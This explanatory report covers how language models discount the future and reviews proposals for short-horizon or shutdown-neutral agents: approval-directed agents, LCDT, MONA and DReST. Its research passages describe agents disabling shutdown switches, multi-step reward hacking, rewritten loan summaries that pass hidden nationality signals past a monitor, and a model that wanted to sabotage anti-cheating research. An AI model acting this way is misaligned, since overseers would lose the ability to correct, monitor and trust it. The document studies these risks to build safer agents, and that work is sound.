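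A model can give different answers even when the question is unchanged. A DeepSeek model switched to the later payment at question 7 once and at question 5 another time. The first answer implies a discount factor of about 0.73 over three weeks, and the second about 0.83. If the model discounted exponentially, it would give a payment one year away roughly nine times as much weight at 0.83 as at 0.73.

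Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found an even larger discrepancy. They gave several models a standard 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists use to estimate k. For two Qwen models, they then varied the later payment in each question, up to twenty times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the answer changed. The table converts each k into 1/k, the delay at which money loses half its value.

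| Respondent and method | k per day | Delay that halves the value |
|---|---|---|
| People without addiction, questionnaire | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients, questionnaire | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B, varying the payment (median) | 0.018 | 56 days |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-8B, varying the payment (median) | 0.057 | 18 days |

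Both models look several times more patient than people on the questionnaire, but more impatient than people when the payment is varied. These medians cover only the questions where the model's answer changed, which for Qwen3-8B was 8 of the 27. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, its answer changed on only 10 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week and gave as its reason that the money would be available immediately.

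The "patient" results are patient only compared with other results on this questionnaire. A k of 0.0016 per day implies a discount rate of 58 percent over the first year, and the human figure implies 475 percent. Home buyers in the same kind of economy discount distant rents at less than 2.6 percent a year. Part of the gap arises because the questionnaire uses small sums and short delays, for which people require the highest returns.

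### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of one, two or five years. These prompts had a right answer, because only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A model that took the deadline into account would always choose it.

Most of the small open models failed. About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the sum that would arrive too late, because it nearly always chose whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the two options, the model chose the same sum in at most 6 percent of cases. Changing the size of the reward made almost no difference.

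The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models followed a crude rule, because they chose the smaller sum for every deadline under ten years and the larger one from ten years on. But a model that understood the task would also switch at ten years. Better evidence is that the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options when deadlines were 20 to 50 years, which both payments would meet.

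With no deadline, the test measures what a model chooses by default. The table shows how often five models chose the larger, later sum.

| Model | Later sum listed second | Later sum listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option came second, so averaging the two columns would wrongly suggest a slight preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had a more stable preference for waiting. Waiting is also the sensible financial choice, since even the smallest later sum amounts to a return of about 18 percent a year. GPT-5.4 chose that sum 62.5 percent of the time and the larger ones every time, so it at least responded to how much it would gain by waiting.

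A single model's stability under reordering can also vary between versions of a task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had one of the steadiest defaults when there was no deadline, but gave some of the least stable answers when there was one. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model found to be stable on one version of a task will be stable on another.

### Looking inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose to study Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 more closely because of its steady default. In one experiment, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the internal activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how much the choice shifted. Several methods of this kind pointed to the later half of the network, layers 17 to 35. The most influential component was the attention mechanism in layer 24, which combines information from different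 parts of the text.

In these layers, the model's activity orders time horizons from seconds to centuries. This ordering is clear at the end of the user's message, but the model's choice becomes visible only over the next few tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), which mark the start of its turn to reply. The model's activity therefore contains the information needed to respect a deadline, but its choice between one and five years depends on which option comes first.

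The researchers could also shift the choice directly by adding a fixed pattern, derived from examples of short-term and long-term answers, to the activity in one of the model's layers. In layer 22, a strong version of this pattern multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. It also moved the model's open-ended answers from dealing with immediate emergencies to discussing strategy, but a slightly stronger version made the writing worse.

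Rios-Sialer and colleagues hope that operators could eventually use such patterns to monitor a model's time horizon and correct it during important tasks. So far the evidence comes mainly from one small model and one kind of investment decision, and the comparison of internal activity without a stated deadline used only ten pairs of prompts. The same layers also carry information about whether earlier steps in a calculation contained errors, so intervening on them might change more than the model's time preferences.

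### From stated choices to actions

These answers are probably weak evidence of how far ahead a model plans when it acts. A participant in a human experiment can receive the money and spend it. A language model that chooses $100 today has nothing to buy, and no time passes for it before the $110 would arrive, so the question has to be about someone else's money or about a person the model is imitating.

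*EconEvals* (2025) tells the model that it is choosing for a user. It estimates an implied interest rate only for models that answer consistently enough, and separately tests whether a model can apply a rate that the user specifies. Such tests are directly relevant to financial advice, where the user receives the model's stated choice. Advice that changes when two options are listed in a different order is a problem for the user, whatever the model's own goals are.

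For many other questions, a model may just be reproducing patterns of human discounting described in its training text. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked the DeepSeek model how it had arrived at its answer, its reply described the task as a classic economics experiment, mentioned David Laibson's work and hyperbolic discounting, and explained the answer as a simulation of a likely human response. A Qwen3 model gave a similar explanation. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are not always accurate, but this one is plausible because descriptions of these experiments are common in training text.

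Imitation would also explain why larger models fit the hyperbolic curve better, since a more capable model should be better at reproducing a well-known human pattern, whether or not it discounts anything itself. Researchers could try to separate imitation from actual discounting by using rewards and delays that don't appear in the literature, such as extra computing time after a certain number of steps. If the hyperbolic curve disappeared, imitation would be the more likely explanation for the original result.

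An experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggests that models sometimes imitate what people write about patience rather than how people choose. They asked Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient and to explain its reasoning. The model chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions, often describing the wait as good practice for recovery. Real heroin patients, however, discount more steeply than other people.

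The fitted curves are also unreliable at long horizons, because the questionnaire covers delays of about six months at most. At 180 days, Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0025 gives a payment a weight of 69 percent. An exponential curve through the same point gives a payment ten years away a weight of 0.05 percent, while the hyperbolic curve gives it 10 percent, nearly 200 times as much.

There is some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to other answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. But these questions were still hypothetical and involved no later steps. The same study found that models moderately favour outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, and that larger models more strongly disfavour outcomes that would give it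 coercive power. It reports these results separately from the discount curves, so it doesn't show whether models that appear more patient also favour gaining power more.

A model could therefore give patient answers about money but act only for immediate reward, or the reverse. In a more informative experiment, an agent would work on a real task in which it could give up some progress now for a larger gain later. Researchers could then delay the gain further, eventually past the end of the task, to find the point at which the agent stops giving up progress for it.

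## Proposals for short-horizon agents and the arguments over them

Designers could try to build a model that is indifferent to the distant future. The main argument for this is that resisting shutdown, gathering resources and deceiving overseers usually require an agent to give something up now for a benefit later. An agent that is indifferent to everything after some point has no reason to give anything up for benefits that would come after it.

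Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) illustrates this with a button. An agent that presses it gains 1 unit of reward in the current episode and loses 10 in the next. Refraining resembles deception, because a deceptive model also accepts less now to get more later. An agent that discounts by γ per episode presses only if 10γ is less than 1, so it refrains for any γ above 0.1. A fully myopic agent always presses, which lets its overseers see what it wants while they can still correct it.

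Researchers have proposed several designs of this kind, and they shorten different things.

| Design | What the designer shortens | Who still considers later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | The agent's aim, which is a high rating for its current action | The overseer who rates it |
| Boxed episodic agent | The period over which the agent wants reward | The agent, until the episode ends |
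| Rewards that shrink with time | The weight of later rewards | The agent, but less and less |
| LCDT agent | What the agent believes its choice can influence | The agent, except for effects that pass through another decision |

### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur needs to optimize only for the rating, even if Hugh cares about effects decades away.

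Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Hugh's judgement limits how well Arthur can perform. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the imagined Hugh more time, computers and assistants, by having Hugh rate small steps in Arthur's reasoning, and eventually by having approval-directed agents help oversee their successors.

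Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly harmless. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, but it wouldn't pursue a distorted goal and conceal the problem. Still, how cautious Arthur is depends on Hugh's rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, Arthur takes the detour.

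Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like this without giving it internal goals of its own. The original design remained a sketch, but the idea carried over into amplification, in which people and AI assistants together supervise a stronger system. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later combined short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward.

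### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. It exchanges text messages with a human operator, who also enters its rewards, and it cares only about reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. By the time anyone could carry out a plan in the outside world, the rewards that the agent cares about are final, so gaining power there would not increase them.

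The agent can still benefit from influence inside the room. If it expects 0.8 units of reward per step and 20 steps remain, it loses 16 units when the operator leaves, so it has a reason to keep the operator there. It can also earn reward with answers that are convincing but wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider such answers a tolerable problem, because operators who discover a bad one can adjust the system and try again. The time limit on each episode also caps how much the agent can gain by persuading the operator to stay.

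A harder problem is that the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator enters. Both theories fit its experience if nobody has ever altered the memory. But if it believed its reward was the stored number, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that number.

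Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent an initial bias against theories that need a lot of memory to predict events within an episode. Predicting the room should take less memory than predicting both the room and the outside world. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a theory that needs ten more units starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

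They prove that if β is small enough, then after some number of episodes the agent will probably stop using theories in which its actions can affect its current rewards through the outside world. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate theories of this kind always need more memory than the true theory. The guarantee also doesn't cover early episodes, before the agent has learned enough.

Nobody can run this algorithm, because the agent would have to consider a set of theories large enough to include a correct account of the whole world. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the same basic design and expresses the hope that it will inform work on safe agents that people can build.

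### Rewards that shrink with time

Thornley's suggestion in *The shutdown problem* is much easier to try. Designers would train an agent with rewards that shrink over time, for example by giving it less for a fact it discovers later. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, an agent that adds up its rewards behaves like one that discounts exponentially.

The difficulty is the link Thornley found between patience and usefulness. Suppose an agent's ordinary work is worth 1 unit per step before discounting, and it can stop for a while to prepare a method that permanently doubles its output. The table shows how patient the agent must be to prepare the method, and how much an agent that patient would give up to avoid a shutdown at the next step if it kept to its ordinary work.

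| Steps of preparation | Lowest γ at which preparing is worthwhile | Most the agent would give up to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 unit |
| 10 | 0.93 | 14 units |
| 100 | 0.993 | 144 units |

An agent willing to prepare for a hundred steps will therefore also sacrifice the equivalent of more than a hundred steps of work to keep running. Interfering with the shutdown button would have to require an even larger sacrifice to deter it.

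### Ignoring one's influence on later decisions

Hubinger wanted to limit how an agent reasons, not just which rewards it receives. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which Hubinger wrote with Adam Shimi, describes one way to do this. The agent has an ordinary model of cause and effect, but when it chooses, it ignores any influence its choice might have on other decisions, including its own later ones.

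Suppose an agent has to match a person's choices over three rounds. A match earns 1 unit in each of the first two rounds and 10 in the last. The agent can predict the person's first two choices. If it deliberately gets both wrong, the person will copy it in the last round. Otherwise the person's last choice is a coin toss. An agent with ordinary foresight fails twice on purpose and gets 10 units, compared with an average of 7 for playing honestly. An LCDT agent doesn't believe that its early choices can affect the person's last one, so it plays honestly.

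The same blind spot makes the agent much less useful. It has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that the request can't change what the person decides. Its safety also depends on recognising decision-makers. If it models a person as a collection of mechanical parts that make no decisions, nothing in LCDT stops it from deceiving that person. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a version that allows influence to pass through one other decision, and found that even this brought deception back in a game like the one above.

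They thought an LCDT agent could still be useful as an imitator. It would work out what a trustworthy but impossibly slow process, such as a person consulting many copies of themselves, would answer, and then give that answer. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2021) did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because LCDT requires designers to specify what counts as an agent, and hoped instead for a more natural class of agents whose goals concern only their own next action, not its consequences.

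Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that some of the most valuable tasks have long-term aims built into them. A microscopic machine, for example, has to work for hours or days after the agent designs it, so something in the system must reason about that period. Hubinger agreed, but replied that such reasoning is safe if it only serves the goal of producing the right action now. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that faithfully imitates a deceptive process will be deceptive too. Hubinger proposed imitating a process that isn't deceptive, but conceded that the person with many copies is probably not capable enough, so the proposal still needed a process that was both safe and powerful enough to be worth imitating.

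### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted goals?

All these designs require an agent whose goals or reasoning really are limited. Myopic training doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example of the robot that goes to A but wants to be at B illustrates. Xu and Hubinger accept this point. So do Richard Ngo, who published a detailed criticism of myopic training in 2020, and Rohin Shah, who defended such training.

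Researchers still disagree about what training is likely to produce. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks the most likely result is a model that wants reward only within the episode, but doesn't consider this obvious. A model might have longer-term goals before reinforcement learning begins, and keep them if nothing selects strongly against them. It might also protect those goals by doing what training rewards. OpenAI likewise distinguishes models that value a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other objective.

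Some weak evidence suggests that a desire for reward can extend beyond an episode. Alex Meinke cites an experiment in which a model learned to get reward by cheating and then wanted to sabotage research against such cheating, so that future instances of itself would have an easier time.

The exact form of a short-term goal may matter too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model that cares only about the return on a single action may be less likely to attempt a takeover than one that cares about reward for the whole episode. Because both would typically behave the same way, the first should be just as useful, but it would also be hard to tell them apart with ordinary tests.

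### How a myopic agent can still act for the future

An agent that cares only about its own episode can sometimes act as though it cared about later ones. In the button example, each agent loses 10 units if its predecessor pressed. Suppose an agent believes that earlier agents reason much as it does, and treats its own choice as evidence of theirs. If its predecessor made the same choice with probability q, pressing yields 1 − 10q on average and refraining yields −10(1 − q). Refraining is better whenever q is above 0.55, even though the agent gives no weight to the next episode.

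Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing harms all agents after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10 percent chance that it is past that step will refrain for its own sake. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed might reason the same way and hide its aims.

Xu and Hubinger suggest building agents that never reason like this, an idea they call "dumb decision theory". A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that common training methods already push models in this direction, because they reinforce each action separately. Methods that select among whole models could have the opposite effect. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure where they are.

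A limited horizon also doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent could be perfectly myopic and want not to press the button. Xu and Hubinger note that for any sequence of actions, some myopic goal would produce it, so showing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. They think the most worrying goals of this kind are unlikely in practice, because training would not easily produce them.

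### Putting a value on what is left

In economic models that cover a limited period, a planner that places no value on what remains at the end runs its capital down to nothing, much as Clark's impatient hunter kills off the animals. A planner that looks only one period ahead treats every period as the last, so it never saves anything.

The usual solution is a terminal value, which gives the planner credit for the capital it leaves behind. In the earlier single-good economy, where satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, the planner with γ = 0.9 saved 45 percent of output while the end was far away. A one-period planner can do exactly the same:

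1. Credit the planner with b × ln(k), where k is the capital it leaves and b is a number that someone else chooses.
2. If output is y and the planner saves a share s, it maximises ln((1 − s)y) + b × ln(sy).
3. The best share is s = b/(1 + b).
4. This is 45 percent if b is about 0.82.

The planner now behaves patiently without looking past the current period. But any mistake in the terminal value carries over into its choices. Halving b lowers the saving rate to 29 percent, and doubling it raises the rate to 62 percent.

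The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, extends this result to other goals. Let V(s) be the highest discounted return that an agent can get from state s. Then

V(s) = the maximum, over all available actions, of R + γV(s′)

where R is the immediate reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to. (If the next state is uncertain, V(s′) is an average.) An agent that plans indefinitely chooses the action for which R + γV(s′) is largest. A one-step agent will choose the same action if its score for each action is R + γV(s′). It doesn't need to care about the next state, because the score already includes what that state is worth.

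The table shows how a one-step agent scores its two options in the original switch-off example, under different values for the next state. In that example, the agent loses five units of reward by disabling the switch.

| Value supplied for the next state | Score for leaving the switch alone | Score for disabling it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −4 | Leave it alone |
| The agent's future reward, with γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 95 | Disable it |
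| The same, but zero if the switch is disabled | 9.6 | −4 | Leave it alone |

The agent is equally myopic in all three rows. In the second, it acts exactly like an agent with γ = 0.99 because whoever supplied the value used that discount factor. In the third, the evaluator still rewards useful long-term work but gives no credit for a future in which nobody can switch the agent off.

### Who supplies the value?

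Ngo's central objection follows from the same equation. If a myopic agent's training gives action a in state s a score of M(s, a), an ordinary long-horizon agent would learn the same behaviour from the reward

M(s, a) − γ × (the highest score available in the next state)

In the second row, disabling the switch has a score of 95, and the highest score at the next step is 100. The formula therefore gives an immediate reward of 95 − 99 = −4. Ngo concludes that if an evaluator's scores are accurate enough to train a capable agent, myopic training rewards the same long-term planning as ordinary training does.

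Myopic training also makes the evaluator's job much harder. In ordinary training for Go, a program can learn from who wins, but a myopic evaluator has to know how good each move is before the game ends. Similarly, someone might have to judge an email before seeing the reply, or a business plan before anyone has tried it. Ngo considers a compromise in which the evaluator waits to see what happens before scoring each action. Waiting provides better information, but it also gives the agent more time to influence the evaluator.

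Ngo's equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its scores. If an agent could spend nine steps arranging to falsify its score on the tenth, ordinary training would reinforce those nine steps because a high score follows them. Myopic training would reinforce them only if the evaluator separately approved of them. This is an advantage for myopic training, though Ngo thinks agents are unlikely to discover such tampering by accident. An agent that did tamper would probably have wanted to before it started.

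Persuasion is harder to rule out. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor must predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may persuade the supervisor, who then scores the first paragraph higher and reinforces the plan. A vaguer prediction is safer but makes it harder to tell whether the novel will be good.

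Xu and Hubinger discuss separating the evaluator's judgement from the action being evaluated, so that the action can't influence the score. They point out that this can never work perfectly, because a person has to learn something about an action to approve it. An evaluator who rejects whatever is hard to explain would also limit the agent to actions with obvious, immediate benefits.

Shah defended myopic training by arguing that small mistakes in approving actions are much less dangerous than small mistakes in rewarding outcomes. In one well-known example, a program in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo replied that a supervisor who approves whatever leads to the most berries will also approve of gathering resources for that purpose. Shah expected the supervisor to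 object once the agent tried to take over the world for berries, and hoped that AI assistance would keep supervisors more capable than the agents they rate.

Shah's argument seems strongest when each dangerous step looks dangerous by itself. The zero in the third row of the table is correct only if the evaluator knows the action disables the switch. If the agent disables the switch through a series of routine software changes, an evaluator who sees only the expected benefits of each change could approve them all.

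Even an evaluator who makes no such mistakes could give an agent long-term goals. Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model on short episodes that reward long-term planning makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. For example, a model that earns approval for each decision that should raise next year's profit might develop the goal of increasing profit itself. It would then have a reason to keep running until next year, even if no one was still scoring its actions.

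## Experiments that shorten or neutralise an agent's horizon

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a one-step agent with a far-sighted evaluator behaves better in practice. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a high reward for a later one and neither action would be enough alone.

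Elliott Thornley and others have tried a different approach, which keeps the agent's long horizon but removes its preference about when it shuts down.

### One-step training with a far-sighted overseer

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole discounted return that follows it in the episode. MONA credits an action at step i with only two things:

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. As in the Bellman example, the score includes a value for what comes next, so a one-step agent can learn to act for the long term. But it learns only long-term plans whose individual steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

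Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's benefit as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing its action at step i has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. This follows because the MONA objective doesn't include later rewards.

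The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model that acquired long-term goals in some other way could still carry out a multi-step hack, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Coding tests and loan decisions

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code earned reward for passing those tests.

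Suppose thorough tests and simple ones both score 0.9, and the code then scores 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1 on the simple ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, crediting the simple tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.4, so it reinforces writing simple tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, which removes the incentive to write simple tests without adding one to write thorough tests.

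Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with MONA and ten with ordinary training, using the same scores. The ordinarily trained models earned more reward than the MONA models but wrote worse code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests. Both groups tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what the models explored.

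The second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. In five training runs with each method, the ordinary models scored higher than they could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mentions of it. Their rewritten applications had started to convey it indirectly.

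To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary models' performance dropped sharply, while the MONA models' performance barely changed.

The ordinary models may not have learned to evade the monitor. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed the information only indirectly. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality from the beginning. The results are better evidence that full-episode training can create hidden signals between steps than that monitoring causes them.

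### More steps of lookahead, more hacking

Both of those tasks have only two steps. To study longer plans, the researchers used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in, but an agent that obstructs the camera can deliver a second box. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties never total more than 0.5 and the second box is always worth the extra steps, provided the training horizon is long enough to credit the obstruction with the later reward.

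The researchers varied how many steps of reward training added up before the overseer's approval took over.

- With perfect approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box as intended. Agents with long enough horizons obstructed the camera.
- With noisy approval, short-horizon agents did the task less reliably, and a longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

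A designer would have to find that intermediate horizon without knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes. In the grid, the researchers could see where hacking began because they already knew what to look for.

An agent trained in this way has the moving window described earlier. Rewards beyond the current window can still affect it indirectly, because they influence how it will act at its next step, which changes what it earns inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than that of ordinary long-horizon training, but they say it is hard to predict.

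### When approval depends on results

MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the copy's success determined the approval. Because the copy was frozen, the two could not adapt to each other, but the model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. It could learn this while still optimising for only one step because the approval for that step now included the result of the hack.

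Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of setting approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The table gives five of them.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Relies on the overseer's understanding of the plan |
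| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The market may foresee that a hack will score well without saying that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world and uses the result | Gives the same incentives as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second option, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right one. Its drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise it as good. Their example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that MONA would probably not have taught, because it looked like a blunder to top players, though it turned out to be brilliant.

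For this reason they did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable. They expect MONA to become more useful once agents can hide a hack from their monitors. Developers who sell agents for long tasks would have a commercial reason to delay adopting it.

### Replacing the ideal overseer

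The grid experiments computed approval from a policy that already did the right thing, which no real overseer could do. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

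| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they are not an independent replication. Only the last row is new, and that agent had about 1/650 as much training as the others. Heath attributes its poor performance to this. Its lack of hacking is also hard to interpret, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to obstruct the camera and push in two. A fair test would train the agents for the same number of steps.

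MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise the hack, but Heath's second classifier learns from examples that someone has already identified as hacks. Even in a well-trained version, the classifier's forecasts may not help against a hack missing from its training examples.

### One-step rewards that still favour planning ahead

Training can also select for long-term behaviour when every reward is immediate. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a test that resembles a prisoner's dilemma between an agent at one step and the same agent at the next. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it by more at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should never cooperate.

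The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several agents side by side and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. Some agents learned to cooperate, even though each was still learning from immediate rewards alone.

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 unit now and raises it by 3 units at the next step. Over ten steps, an agent that always cooperates loses 10 units and gains 27, while one that never cooperates gets nothing. If the outer loop compares totals, it copies the cooperator. Krueger and colleagues also found that Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, sometimes produced cooperation with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In a simulated recommendation service, strong outer-loop training improved the system's performance partly by changing the users it served.

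The remedy is to keep moving the agents between copies of the environment. The 3 units from cooperating then go to whichever agent arrives next, so they don't lead the outer loop to favour the agent that cooperated.

The same thing could happen with MONA if a developer trained twenty models with it and released the one with the best results after a month of use. That choice is an outer loop with a one-month horizon, and the theorem about incentives doesn't cover it. Selection among only twenty models would be weak, but it would grow stronger if the developer repeated the process over many generations.

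### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley's Third Theorem, on what patient agents will give up to influence their shutdown, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. These agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a whole run up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would prefer finding five facts in a short run to finding three in an equally short run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

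The researchers define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference between two options if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

Together with some further conditions, POST implies a property that Thornley calls Neutrality. A neutral agent never accepts a worse result at every possible run length just to make some lengths more likely. In one test, a model has to write a legal brief and could shut down early or late:

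| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend effort on running longer | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score makes the effort, but a neutral agent doesn't, because doing so would make the brief two points worse whether shutdown came early or late.

Neutrality would also remove the problem in the switch-off example. If both choices leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, disabling the switch leaves the agent five units worse off whether shutdown comes early or late. The agent therefore declines at any γ, and can be as patient as its work requires. But if disabling the switch were certain to work and leaving it alone were certain to end the run, Neutrality would not apply. A POST agent would then choose at random and sometimes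 disable the switch. The proposal therefore relies on real situations always being uncertain enough for Neutrality to apply.

### How the reward works

To train such agents, the researchers use a reward they call DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task many times and can't tell the repetitions apart. On repetition i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

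where c is its score, m is the best score possible for the run length it chose, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m means a long run earns no more than a short one if the agent does equally well for the time it has. The first factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always gets the best score for the length it chooses. Over 32 repetitions, it earns about 15.9 if it always chooses the same length and about 32.7 on average if it tosses a coin each time.

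Two scores measure how well the training has worked. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that it chooses each length. With two lengths, the score is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 1 for an even split. The usefulness score is the agent's score divided by the best possible score for the length it chose, averaged over its choices.

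### Results up to October 2026

After early tests on very simple agents, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied DReST to neural networks that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. On grids they had not seen, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality and DReST agents scored about 0.75. The DReST agents were also 11 or 17 percent more useful, depending on the training algorithm, which the researchers had not expected. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

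They also fine-tuned a language model and in April reported that it was almost perfectly neutral. They later found that the order of the options had produced part of this result, a problem that also affects many other tests of models' time preferences. The October 2026 update of the paper replaces that result with tests on four larger models, which reason before answering and see the options in different orders.

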